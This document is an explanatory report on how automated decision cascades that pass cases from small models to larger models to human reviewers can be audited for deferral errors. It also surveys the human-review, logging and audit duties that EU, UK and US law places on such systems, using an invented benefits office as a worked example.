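# Auditing automated decision cascades and assigning responsibility for their deferral errors

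## How a decision cascade works and where it goes wrong

A decision cascade is a series of deciders, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which each decider either settles a case or passes it to the next. In the form that became common with language models, a small model comes first, a larger and more expensive model second, and a human last. Organisations build cascades because most cases in a large stream are routine. Paying a trained officer to read every case is expensive and changes few outcomes, but a small model working alone gets too many of the hard cases wrong.

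Deferral means passing a case on instead of deciding it. Each stage has a deferral rule that determines whether it decides or defers, usually by comparing a confidence score (the model's estimate of its own chance of being right) with a threshold. The human who receives deferred cases is the reviewer. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a human, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and normally raises selective accuracy, provided the scores are reliable. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish cascading from routing, in which a separate program picks one model for each query at the start. A cascade tries the cheaper model first and escalates only if its answer looks inadequate. Production systems often combine the two.

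An audit of a cascade in use has to examine how cases move between deciders as well as how good each decider is, because a strong model can't help with a case it never receives, and a careful reviewer can do little with one that arrives late or half-documented.

### A cascade with three tiers

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a simple cascade with three stages. A base model answers first; in the main experiments it is Llama-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. The second stage is a larger model, Llama-8B, and the third is a human expert. The cases are multiple-choice questions from school science and medical examinations, so every answer is either right or wrong.

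The system attaches two numbers to each model's answer. In the most competitive method Fanconi and van der Schaar tried, a model reads the question and the proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The raw score is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the total probability it gives to "yes" and "no". The larger model can check the smaller one's answer this way, which costs less than writing its own because generating text costs more than reading it. These raw scores tend to cluster at the overconfident end, so the researchers correct them with a Bayesian logistic regression fitted on 100 questions with known answers. The corrected scores are meant to be calibrated, which means they should match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

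The regression returns a spread of plausible probabilities for each answer. The mean is the confidence score, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty score. Two answers can both have a confidence of 0.55 but differ in uncertainty. A small uncertainty means the probability is reliably close to even, while a large one means the 0.55 estimate is itself unreliable.

Three thresholds turn these numbers into decisions: one for the base model's confidence, which starts at 0.5, and one for each model's uncertainty, which start at 0.05. If the base model's uncertainty is too high, the case goes straight to the human and skips the large model altogether. If the uncertainty is acceptable and the confidence is above its threshold, the base model's answer stands. If the uncertainty is acceptable but the confidence is not, the large model answers afresh, and that answer stands unless the large model's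 own uncertainty is too high, in which case the human decides. (The third line of the printed equation repeats the base model's uncertainty test where the large model's belongs; the training formulas later in the paper have it right.)

In an example with invented scores, the base model answers a medical question with B, at confidence 0.42 and uncertainty 0.03. The uncertainty is under the 0.05 limit, so the system doesn't send the question to the expert yet. But the confidence is under 0.5, so the system discards B and the large model answers the question from scratch. It picks D with uncertainty 0.07, which is over the limit, so the expert decides. If the base model's confidence had been 0.62, the system would have returned B without further review. If its uncertainty had been 0.08, the question would have gone straight to the expert, whatever the confidence.

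The rule has no confidence threshold for the large model. Suppose D had come back with a confidence of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The system would still send D out because its uncertainty is low, even though, by the system's own estimate, D would be wrong seven times in ten.

### What the system minimises

The thresholds do not stay at their starting values. The system adjusts them to reduce a quantity that the paper calls system risk:

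$$R = P(\text{error and no abstention}) + \lambda_c \, E[\text{cost}] + \lambda_a \, P(\text{abstention})$$

Abstention here means deferring a case to the human expert. The first term is the probability of an unflagged error, a wrong answer that the system issued on its own. The second is the average computing cost, and the third is the share of cases deferred to the expert. The weights λ_c and λ_a put computing cost and abstentions on the same scale as errors. In the experiments λ_a is 0.1, so ten abstentions count as much as one unflagged error.

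Computation is measured as the model's size in billions of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes, with each output token counting as five input tokens. For a question of 200 tokens and an answer of 100, the base model uses 700 units and the large one 5,600, excluding the checking step. With λ_c at 0.00001, that adds 0.007 and 0.056 to the risk, compared with 0.1 for a referral and 1 for an unflagged error. Different weights would give a different system, and choosing them is more a value judgement than a technical one. With these weights, the cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone on three of the four question sets.

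Each referral carries a fixed penalty of 0.1, whether the expert is right or wrong and however long the answer takes. The system then stores the expert's answer as the truth and uses it to tune its thresholds. This is harmless when the answers come from an answer key to examination questions, but in an office, reviewers' mistakes would affect the rule that decides which cases they receive.

The training loss printed in the paper also differs from the objective above. It replaces the first term with one minus the expected share of correct machine answers. A case referred to the human expert has no machine answer, so it counts as a full error, and the referral adds 1.1 to the loss instead of 0.1. Under this loss, there would never be a reason to call the expert. The mistake may well be in the write-up and not in the code, but it is a good reason to check the objective in the code.

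### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a classifier decline uncertain cases is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied it in optical character recognition in 1957 and worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Rejecting uncertain cases made the remaining classifications more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the research that followed. Later work built this reject option into the model's training, with a fixed penalty for each rejection, but did not address what happened to the rejected cases.

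Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected to the fixed penalty for rejecting a case, because the person who then decides the case is better at some cases than at others. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at the non-pigmented kind, so a reject rule would pass all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the receiver's actual loss on each case. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the receiver's loss never varies, as with a doctor who is always right. They concluded that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline, not just the model. Fanconi and van der Schaar's objective applies a fixed penalty to each referral, so by this standard it still belongs to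 the reject-option tradition, even though their cascade ends with a human.

Leitão and colleagues give practical reasons why learning to defer has not replaced the simple threshold. The method needs a human decision on every training case, including those that humans would not normally see. It also does not account for how many cases people can handle. In fraud detection, their running example, analysts might have time to review only 5% of purchases, so the system cannot send every case to its best decider.

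FrugalGPT extended cascades to language models in 2023. It calls models in order of cost and stops when a scoring program accepts the answer. Newer designs hand over earlier. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) lets a small model hand over partway through its reasoning, and identifies "confidently wrong" answers as the main failure. A confidence threshold does not catch a wrong answer that has a high confidence score.

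### Cascades in use in 2026

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada runs one of the better documented government cascades. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* sets out the steps for visitor records, which concern temporary residents already in the country. A tool sorts the applications by complexity and approves the eligibility part of the routine ones. Everything else goes to an officer for a full manual review. An officer also runs the security and criminal checks on the files that the tool approved, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. According to the department's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal, so the tool can make only favourable eligibility findings on its own. The department's *Uses of technology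 across the department* lists several programmes, including work permit extensions, that run on rules written entirely by officers, so the first stage of a cascade need not be a language model or any other learned model.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at TikTok that labels videos for problems such as clickbait. One annotator used to label each video. Now the system accepts the model's label if the score is above an upper limit or below a lower one. If the score falls in between, a human annotator also labels the video, and a second human breaks the tie if the first disagrees with the model. Human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. The labels are used to train and measure other systems and do not take a video down by themselves.

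In Utah, the design and the practice differed for a time. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that a system from the start-up Doctronic would renew some prescriptions without a physician's signature and escalate uncertain cases to clinicians. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), which answered a call to suspend the pilot, described the programme as being in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every refill, so coverage was zero whatever the deferral rule. For comparison, a government answer in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, reported that the state's tax offices handled 18% of income tax cases fully automatically in 2025, using a risk-management system without AI to sort cases.

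### Three deferral errors

A missed deferral occurs when the system acts alone and is wrong where the next decider would have been right. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* contains a clear example. Canada's Employment Insurance programme had a backlog of old claims awaiting recalculation, and the department developed a model to predict which recalculations would change nothing, so that it could close those files. The model identifies no-change claims with 90% accuracy. In the worst case in the assessment, the model marks a file as "no change" when the claimant is entitled to a higher rate. An officer who recalculated the claim would have found the error, but the file is closed and the claimant may never learn that they were owed money. The department's safeguards include random manual spot checks.

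A needless deferral occurs when the system hands a person a case it would have decided correctly, which wastes money, causes delay or leads to a worse decision. Such deferrals are common in Canadian visitor records, where officers approve most of the applications that the tool sends them. The tool can approve applications but not refuse them, so automatic approval would have given these applicants the same result without the wait for an officer. The deferral rule is not necessarily at fault, since it may have been unable to distinguish these applicants in advance from those an officer would refuse.

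In a handover failure, the system is right to defer, but the receiver decides wrongly, too late or on poor information. Suppose a prescription system refers a renewal to a clinician because of a possible drug interaction. The clinician might open the file four days later, when the patient has run out of tablets, or open it at once, see the drug's name but not the warning that prompted the deferral, and sign. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can also cause a handover failure when the file includes the model's draft answer.

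Deferral error is the common name for all of these. Telling them apart takes two answers to the same case, the stage's own and the next decider's:

| Stage's own answer | Next decider's answer | If the stage acts | If the stage defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct decision | Needless deferral: money or delay |
| Right | Wrong | Correct decision | Needless deferral: a worse decision |
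| Wrong | Right | Missed deferral | Correct decision, or a handover failure if it comes too late |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong decision, but no deferral error | Handover failure |

The bottom row matters because deciders often make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cascade in which JEV, a model that judges other models' answers, passes its doubtful cases to the stronger GPT-6. On one benchmark, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones. Deferring those 15 cases to GPT-6 would not have corrected them. Chen and colleagues found the same limit at TikTok, where a second or third model often gave the same label as the first, so it added little to a vote. An auditor who counts every automated error as a missed deferral will overestimate how much a better threshold can help.

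Evaluations of deferral rules also tend to omit reviewers' mistakes. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, score a rule for content moderation by four outcomes. They penalize trusting a wrong label as a missed error and escalating a correct one as an unnecessary review. Trusting a correct label carries no penalty, and escalating a wrong one counts as an error caught. This scheme treats reviewers as always right, so handover failures cannot occur in it. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), on a cascade for legal cases, warns, however, that deferring to a human does not guarantee an improvement.

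### An invented benefits office

The worked example throughout is an invented office with invented figures. It receives 100,000 benefit applications a year. A small model scores each application and decides it alone if its confidence is 0.90 or above. The rest go to a large model, which decides most of them and passes the remainder to human reviewers. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. The company that built and sold the system is the provider.

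| Decider | Applications decided | Share wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70,000 | 2% | 1,400 |
| Large model | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Reviewers | 10,000 | 12% | 1,200 |
| Whole office | 100,000 | 3.6% | 3,600 |

Coverage is 90%, selective accuracy is about 97.3%, and overall accuracy is 96.4%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for finding deferral errors, because a needless deferral counts as a success if the final decision is right, however long the applicant waited and whatever the review cost. It also doesn't show which stage of the cascade made the errors. A neighbouring office whose small model made 700 errors and whose reviewers made 1,900 would also report 96.4%, but it would need quite different repairs.

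Splitting the errors by decider helps, but it doesn't show whether reviewers should be given less work. Reviewers err six times as often as the small model, but they receive only the 10,000 applications that neither model settled. If the large model would have got a third of those wrong, the reviewers' 12% error rate is a large improvement. If it would have got only 5% wrong, the office is paying for reviews that add errors. The table doesn't show how often the large model would have been wrong on these applications, so either is possible.

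The small model's 2% error rate is also an average. If its scores are calibrated, it is wrong on about one in ten applications that barely reach 0.90, but many easy cases near 0.99 lower the average. A slightly higher threshold would affect only those marginal applications.

The number of missed deferrals among the small model's 1,400 errors depends on what the large model would have answered, and the number among the large model's 1,000 errors depends on what the reviewers would have decided. The office has no record of these answers, because an application that a model settled went no further. To get them, the office has to draw a random audit sample that includes cases the system decided alone, have independent experts decide the sampled cases again, and put the same cases to the next decider in line. Even the total of 3,600 errors is known here only because the office is invented. A real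 office would have to estimate it from such a sample.

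## What the law requires of human review, records and audits

The hypothetical benefits office decides 90,000 of its 100,000 applications a year without a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers each decision about a person separately, and whether it applies depends on whether a human had a real part in that decision. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate machinery or toys, requires that people be able to oversee the system as a whole. The same cascade can therefore satisfy the AI Act and still need a legal justification under the GDPR for each of the 90,000 decisions. The GDPR has applied since 2018, while the AI Act's duties for a system like this one start on 2 December 2027.

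### Decisions that no human takes

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is about them, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's highest court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. It therefore applies even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests a right that a person has to claim.

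An organisation therefore needs to meet one of the GDPR's three exceptions before it switches the system on. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, be based on the person's explicit consent, or be authorised by EU or national law that lays down safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

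A decision on a benefit claim easily meets the conditions. The office can't offset the 90,000 automated decisions with the 10,000 that reviewers make, because reviewing one applicant's file doesn't give the next applicant a human review. A random audit sample is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't help here either, because an expert who decides a case again three months later had no part in the original decision. The contract exception hardly fits a public benefit, and consent is doubtful when the applicant needs the money, so in practice the office needs legislation that authorises automated decisions.

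Article 22 is stricter about special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin and religion. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Disability benefit claims contain health data, so a confidence threshold is not enough as a deferral rule. Without consent or such a law, the office has to send these claims to a person, even if the small model's confidence is 0.99.

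The article is not limited to refusals. A grant also has legal effects, so the wording does not exclude a cascade that can only approve, such as the Canadian tool for visitor records, though few of the people it approves will want to complain.

### Scores that a human follows

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether a credit score could itself be a decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

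The CJEU ruled against SCHUFA, holding that producing the score is automated decision-making when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract (quoted by Mondaq). The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, having a human at the bank made no difference if that person followed the score nearly every time. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the applicant would have rights against the bank, which did not know how the score was produced, but not against the agency, which did.

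For a cascade, the judgment matters most for the cases that reach a person. Suppose the office's large model attaches a draft decision to each of the 10,000 files it defers. If reviewers almost always follow the drafts, each draft may count as the decision, and Article 22 would then cover all 100,000 applications.

An auditor should measure how often reviewers uphold drafts that propose a refusal, because the overall agreement rate can mislead. In SCHUFA, the equivalent finding was that the bank refused nearly all applicants with low scores. Suppose that 2,000 drafts propose a refusal and 8,000 a grant, and that reviewers uphold 1,980 of the refusals but change 1,780 of the grants. They agree with 82% of the drafts overall, which looks like independent judgement, yet an applicant whose draft proposes a refusal has only a 1% chance of a different result. This does not prove that the reviewers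 are rubber-stamping, since the refusals may be correct, but it is the pattern the court relied on. The court did not say what percentage would count as "drawing strongly" on a score.

The judgment also complicates the division of responsibility between provider and deployer. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the duty under Article 22 stays with the organisation that decides about the person, regardless of who built the software. That is right for a benefits office that runs a purchased model on its own files. But SCHUFA was not the lender, and the court still held that it was making decisions. A provider that compiles its own scores on people and sells them to several offices looks more like SCHUFA than a software supplier.

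### What makes a review meaningful

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the leading judgment on token human review on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only raised the suspicion and that a specialist team then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, the lower court had accepted this account and found meaningful human intervention because deactivation required a unanimous decision by two employees.

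The appeal court disagreed. In a judgment cited as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, it found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and, as Turner (2023) reports, it treated the decisions as solely automated. The court's reasons concern evidence more than numbers of staff. The team worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples of a case in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and only then decided whether to make the block permanent. Uber had also failed to make clear what qualifications the reviewers had, as TaxiPoint reports. (WageIndicator lists the judgment under 796, the number of a sister case, and its closing paragraph gives the opposite result from the reasoning it summarises.)

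For an auditor, a written procedure is weak evidence of meaningful human review. Uber's two signatures did not satisfy the court, but records of reviewers asking for more information, hearing the person affected and sometimes reaching a different result might have. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber and Ola judgments, explains that the European data protection authorities' guidelines likewise require the person who intervenes to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

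The court also ordered Uber to explain its decisions, including the factors it had considered and their weight. Six months later it ruled that Uber had not complied and imposed €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, and notes that the Austrian regulator had read the right more broadly in 2020. On the Dutch reading, the benefits office owes this kind of explanation to the 90,000 applicants whom no human considered, but not to the 10,000 whose cases went to a genuine reviewer. Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation that does not depend on full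 automation.

A second Uber case concerns drivers' accounts that software blocked before any human review. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022 (PPC Land, 2026). The software had blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, says that even the temporary blocks were automated decisions, given the "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers could not earn while they were blocked. Uber is appealing, and Hennis notes that the company says people are involved in these decisions today.

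If the reasoning is upheld on appeal, it will apply to many deferrals. Suppose the benefits office stops an existing payment as soon as the system flags a claim, and a reviewer looks at the claim three weeks later. The reviewer makes the final decision, but the software alone made the decision to stop the payment. An auditor should therefore check what happens to a person while a deferred case waits. The reasoning applies less clearly to a new applicant who is waiting for an answer, because the system has not yet changed anything for them.

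### The AI Act's duties from December 2027

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, or systems embedded in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

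If a system is already in use when the high-risk duties start, the duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The invented office could thus run its present cascade until then without meeting the duties, as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged.

*Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* of the Act matter most for auditing a cascade. The European Commission's online edition gives their current text. The July regulation changed when they apply but not their wording.

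**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override that output "in any particular situation" and stop the system.

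Article 14 does not generally require a person to see every case. An exception applies when a system identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric feature. Two competent people must then normally confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. The legislators wrote no such rule for benefits, hiring or credit, so a cascade with 90% coverage is compatible with Article 14 in principle. With 70,000 small-model decisions, however, a supervisor's power to override means little unless complaints, alerts or random samples bring wrong decisions to a person's attention. Article 14 does not specifically mention any of these or set a minimum share of cases for review.

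Article 14 also names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that providers must enable awareness of it. A warning in the reviewers' software might partly meet this duty, but reviewers who know about the bias can still give in to it, so an audit has to measure what they do.

**Deployer duties.** Article 26 requires the benefits office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The duty to tell people also covers systems that only assist a decision, so it extends to the 10,000 applicants whose cases reach a reviewer. If the office has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An audit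 can provide that reason, for example by showing that the small model refuses many people who are entitled to help.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that evidence of oversight include a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. In a cascade, most of the recommended evidence comes from documenting the deferral rule and what follows from it.

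**Records.** Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. It does not specify that a benefits cascade must log confidence scores, thresholds or the reason for a deferral.

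*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. In a handover, for example, a log can show that the system deferred a case at 10:04 and a reviewer closed it at 10:06, but not what the reviewer could see. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for benefits cases. An applicant who discovers an underpayment after a year may find that the log is gone, although the office would then have to justify six months as a suitable period.

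None of these three articles requires the office to commission an independent audit. Monitoring is compulsory, but the office may do it itself.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Testing whether a cascade treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the ethnicity of at least some applicants, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, added by the July regulation, extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the benefits office can rely on it now. The office does not need Article 4a to test for differences by sex or age, because these are not special categories.

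The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be sufficient. The organisation must limit reuse, control access, document its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also keep the data from other parties, so an office that sends applicants' ethnicity to an external auditor risks breaking this condition. It is safer for the office's own staff to run the auditor's tests and hand over only the totals. Article 4a permits deployers to carry out such tests but does not oblige them to.

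### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. These generally allow an organisation to take significant decisions by automated means alone if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions based on special categories of data.

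A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. When judging this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The test still applies to each decision, so the 90,000 automated cases and the 10,000 reviewed ones remain legally different. For most benefits, the office no longer needs a special exception for the 90,000, but it must provide a working way for anyone who asks to get human review. For a disability benefit, the restriction returns because the decision uses health data, and the office again cannot choose which cases to defer by confidence score alone.

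The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, wrote its AI guidance on meaningful review for the older Article 22. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation together with other relevant factors, have the authority and competence to go against it, and not apply it routinely.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wrote, in a report of 14 September 2026, that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It said reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, discusses the report in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) and adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. A well-trained reviewer with 200 files a day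 may still lack that power.

The committee's report also recommends a risk-based AI bill and prior approval for high-risk systems, but these are proposals to the government and are not yet binding. Separately, UK equality law applies to both automated and human decisions.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law corresponding to Article 22. The rules come from cities and states, and most cover particular kinds of decisions.

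Unlike the EU rules, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law therefore covers a hiring cascade whose first model rejects people by itself, but probably not one that sends every candidate to a recruiter who treats the score as one minor factor.

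The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or scores them above the median. It does not measure whether decisions are right or record which candidates the tool defers. A tool could select men and women at equal rates while sending far more women than men into a slow manual queue, and the required figures might not show this.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published bias audits. They could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether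 their tools fall under it.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision technology that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions in fields such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They define human involvement unusually clearly: the person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. As in Europe, the test is how each decision was made, so the rules can apply to only those of a business's decisions that no one reviewed in this way. They would not cover a government benefits office, because it is not a business. Separate California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision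 systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covered systems that make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in making them, and it provided for appeals of adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and legislators reconsidered its text that year. An auditor there should work from the current statute and treat summaries of the 2024 version with caution.

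### Questions the law leaves open

It is still unsettled whether a deferral is itself a decision. The rule that sends one applicant to a reviewer and another to an instant refusal clearly affects them both, but it determines who or what decides each case, not the outcome. Courts may soon have to consider a related question. In a class action described on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software chooses which driver to offer a ride. If allocating work can be a decision about the driver, then deferring an applicant's case and delaying it by six weeks could also be a decision about that applicant.

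The AI Act raises a different problem, because it attaches duties to systems and a cascade may contain several. The office's small model, large model and deferral rule could come from three providers. The Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided they do not profile people. The maker of a program that only sorts files might claim this exemption, even though the sorting determines which applicants a human sees. The July regulation also leaves open whether lowering a threshold is a significant change in design. If the office lowered the small model's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, the code would barely change, but thousands more people might get their answer from the small model alone.

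All these tests also treat a human as a safeguard without requiring the human to do better than the machine on the cases reviewed. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competent reviewers but sets no error rate for them. If the invented office's reviewers genuinely review the 10,000 applications, the office needs no exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for those decisions, even if the reviewers make more errors than the large model would have made.

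## Setting up the audit: scope, auditors, records and timing

The AI Act leaves the hypothetical benefits office largely free to choose how it checks its own cascade. Before testing any decisions, the office has to decide what the audit covers, who conducts it, what the system records about each case and when to repeat the audit. The records need particular care because an auditor can redo a badly designed test but can't recover a confidence score that the system didn't save.

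### Mapping the whole cascade

The first step is to map every point where a case can stop, wait or change hands. The office's map starts with the software that reads the application forms, because a misread income figure affects every later stage. It then lists the small and large models, with their versions and thresholds (0.90 and 0.85 in this example), and the reviewers' queue. For each item, the map lists the team or company that can change it and the date of the last change.

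Fallbacks are easy to leave out of an audit because they run only when something breaks. Suppose the software issues the small model's answer whenever the large model takes more than 30 seconds to respond. It would then treat an application that the small model scored at 0.60 as if it had passed the 0.90 threshold. A full queue can have a similar effect. The reviewers handle 10,000 applications a year, about 40 per working day. If the software stops sending them cases once 200 are waiting, whether an applicant gets a human decision depends partly on how busy the office is that week.

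Counting cases is a good way to find paths missing from the map. The small model passes on 30,000 applications a year, or 2,500 in an average month. If the large model's logs for such a month contain only 2,300 of them, the other 200 took a different route.

Auditing each model separately would miss errors in the deferral rule. Suppose the small model would be wrong on 8% of all applications, or 8,000 a year, if it had to decide every one. Because it is usually unsure when it is wrong, the rule sends most of these applications to the large model, and the small model issues only 1,400 wrong decisions. Now suppose a software update breaks the rule, so that it picks the small model's 70,000 applications at random. An audit of the small model alone would still find an error rate of 8%, because the model hasn't changed. The coverage figures would also look normal, because it still decides the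 same number of cases. But it now issues 5,600 wrong decisions instead of 1,400. The large model might even appear to improve, since it now receives easier applications.

People who evaluate the most advanced AI systems have run into the same problem. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations describes how performance depends on the "harness", the software around a model that controls how it uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A benefits cascade is much simpler than the AI agents discussed in both documents, but its deferral rule is also software around a model, and it determines whether the model's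 answer reaches an applicant.

### Choosing an auditor

An internal team costs the least and can start immediately. It knows the fallbacks, already has the logs, and can test for ethnic bias without sending sensitive data outside the office. But the managers who chose the threshold may also set the team's budget. A hired auditor is more independent and can compare the office with others, but the office pays the fee, sets the questions and can hire someone else next year. A regulator with the right legal powers can demand logs from the provider as well as the office. It may lack the time or skill to use them, though, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests.

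The benefits office can reasonably have its own staff run the routine checks, while an outside auditor picks the cases and verifies the results once a year. The auditor should pick the cases because an office that chooses its own can leave out the awkward ones, even unintentionally.

How much an outside auditor can learn depends mostly on the records and access the office provides. With outcomes alone, the auditor can have experts decide a sample of closed cases again to estimate the overall error rate, 3.6% in the example, but can't tell which stage made the errors. Logs and confidence scores let the auditor sort the errors by stage, check that the software applied the right threshold, and compare stated confidence with actual accuracy. To find missed deferrals, the auditor also needs access to the working system to run stored cases through the next decider.

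Documents and interviews can help, but they leave the auditor dependent on the organisation's account of itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, relied partly on such evidence when it reviewed a February 2026 risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

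### Terms of access and publication

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators study far more powerful systems than a benefits cascade, but any outside auditor has to negotiate what it can see, who pays, and what it may publish.

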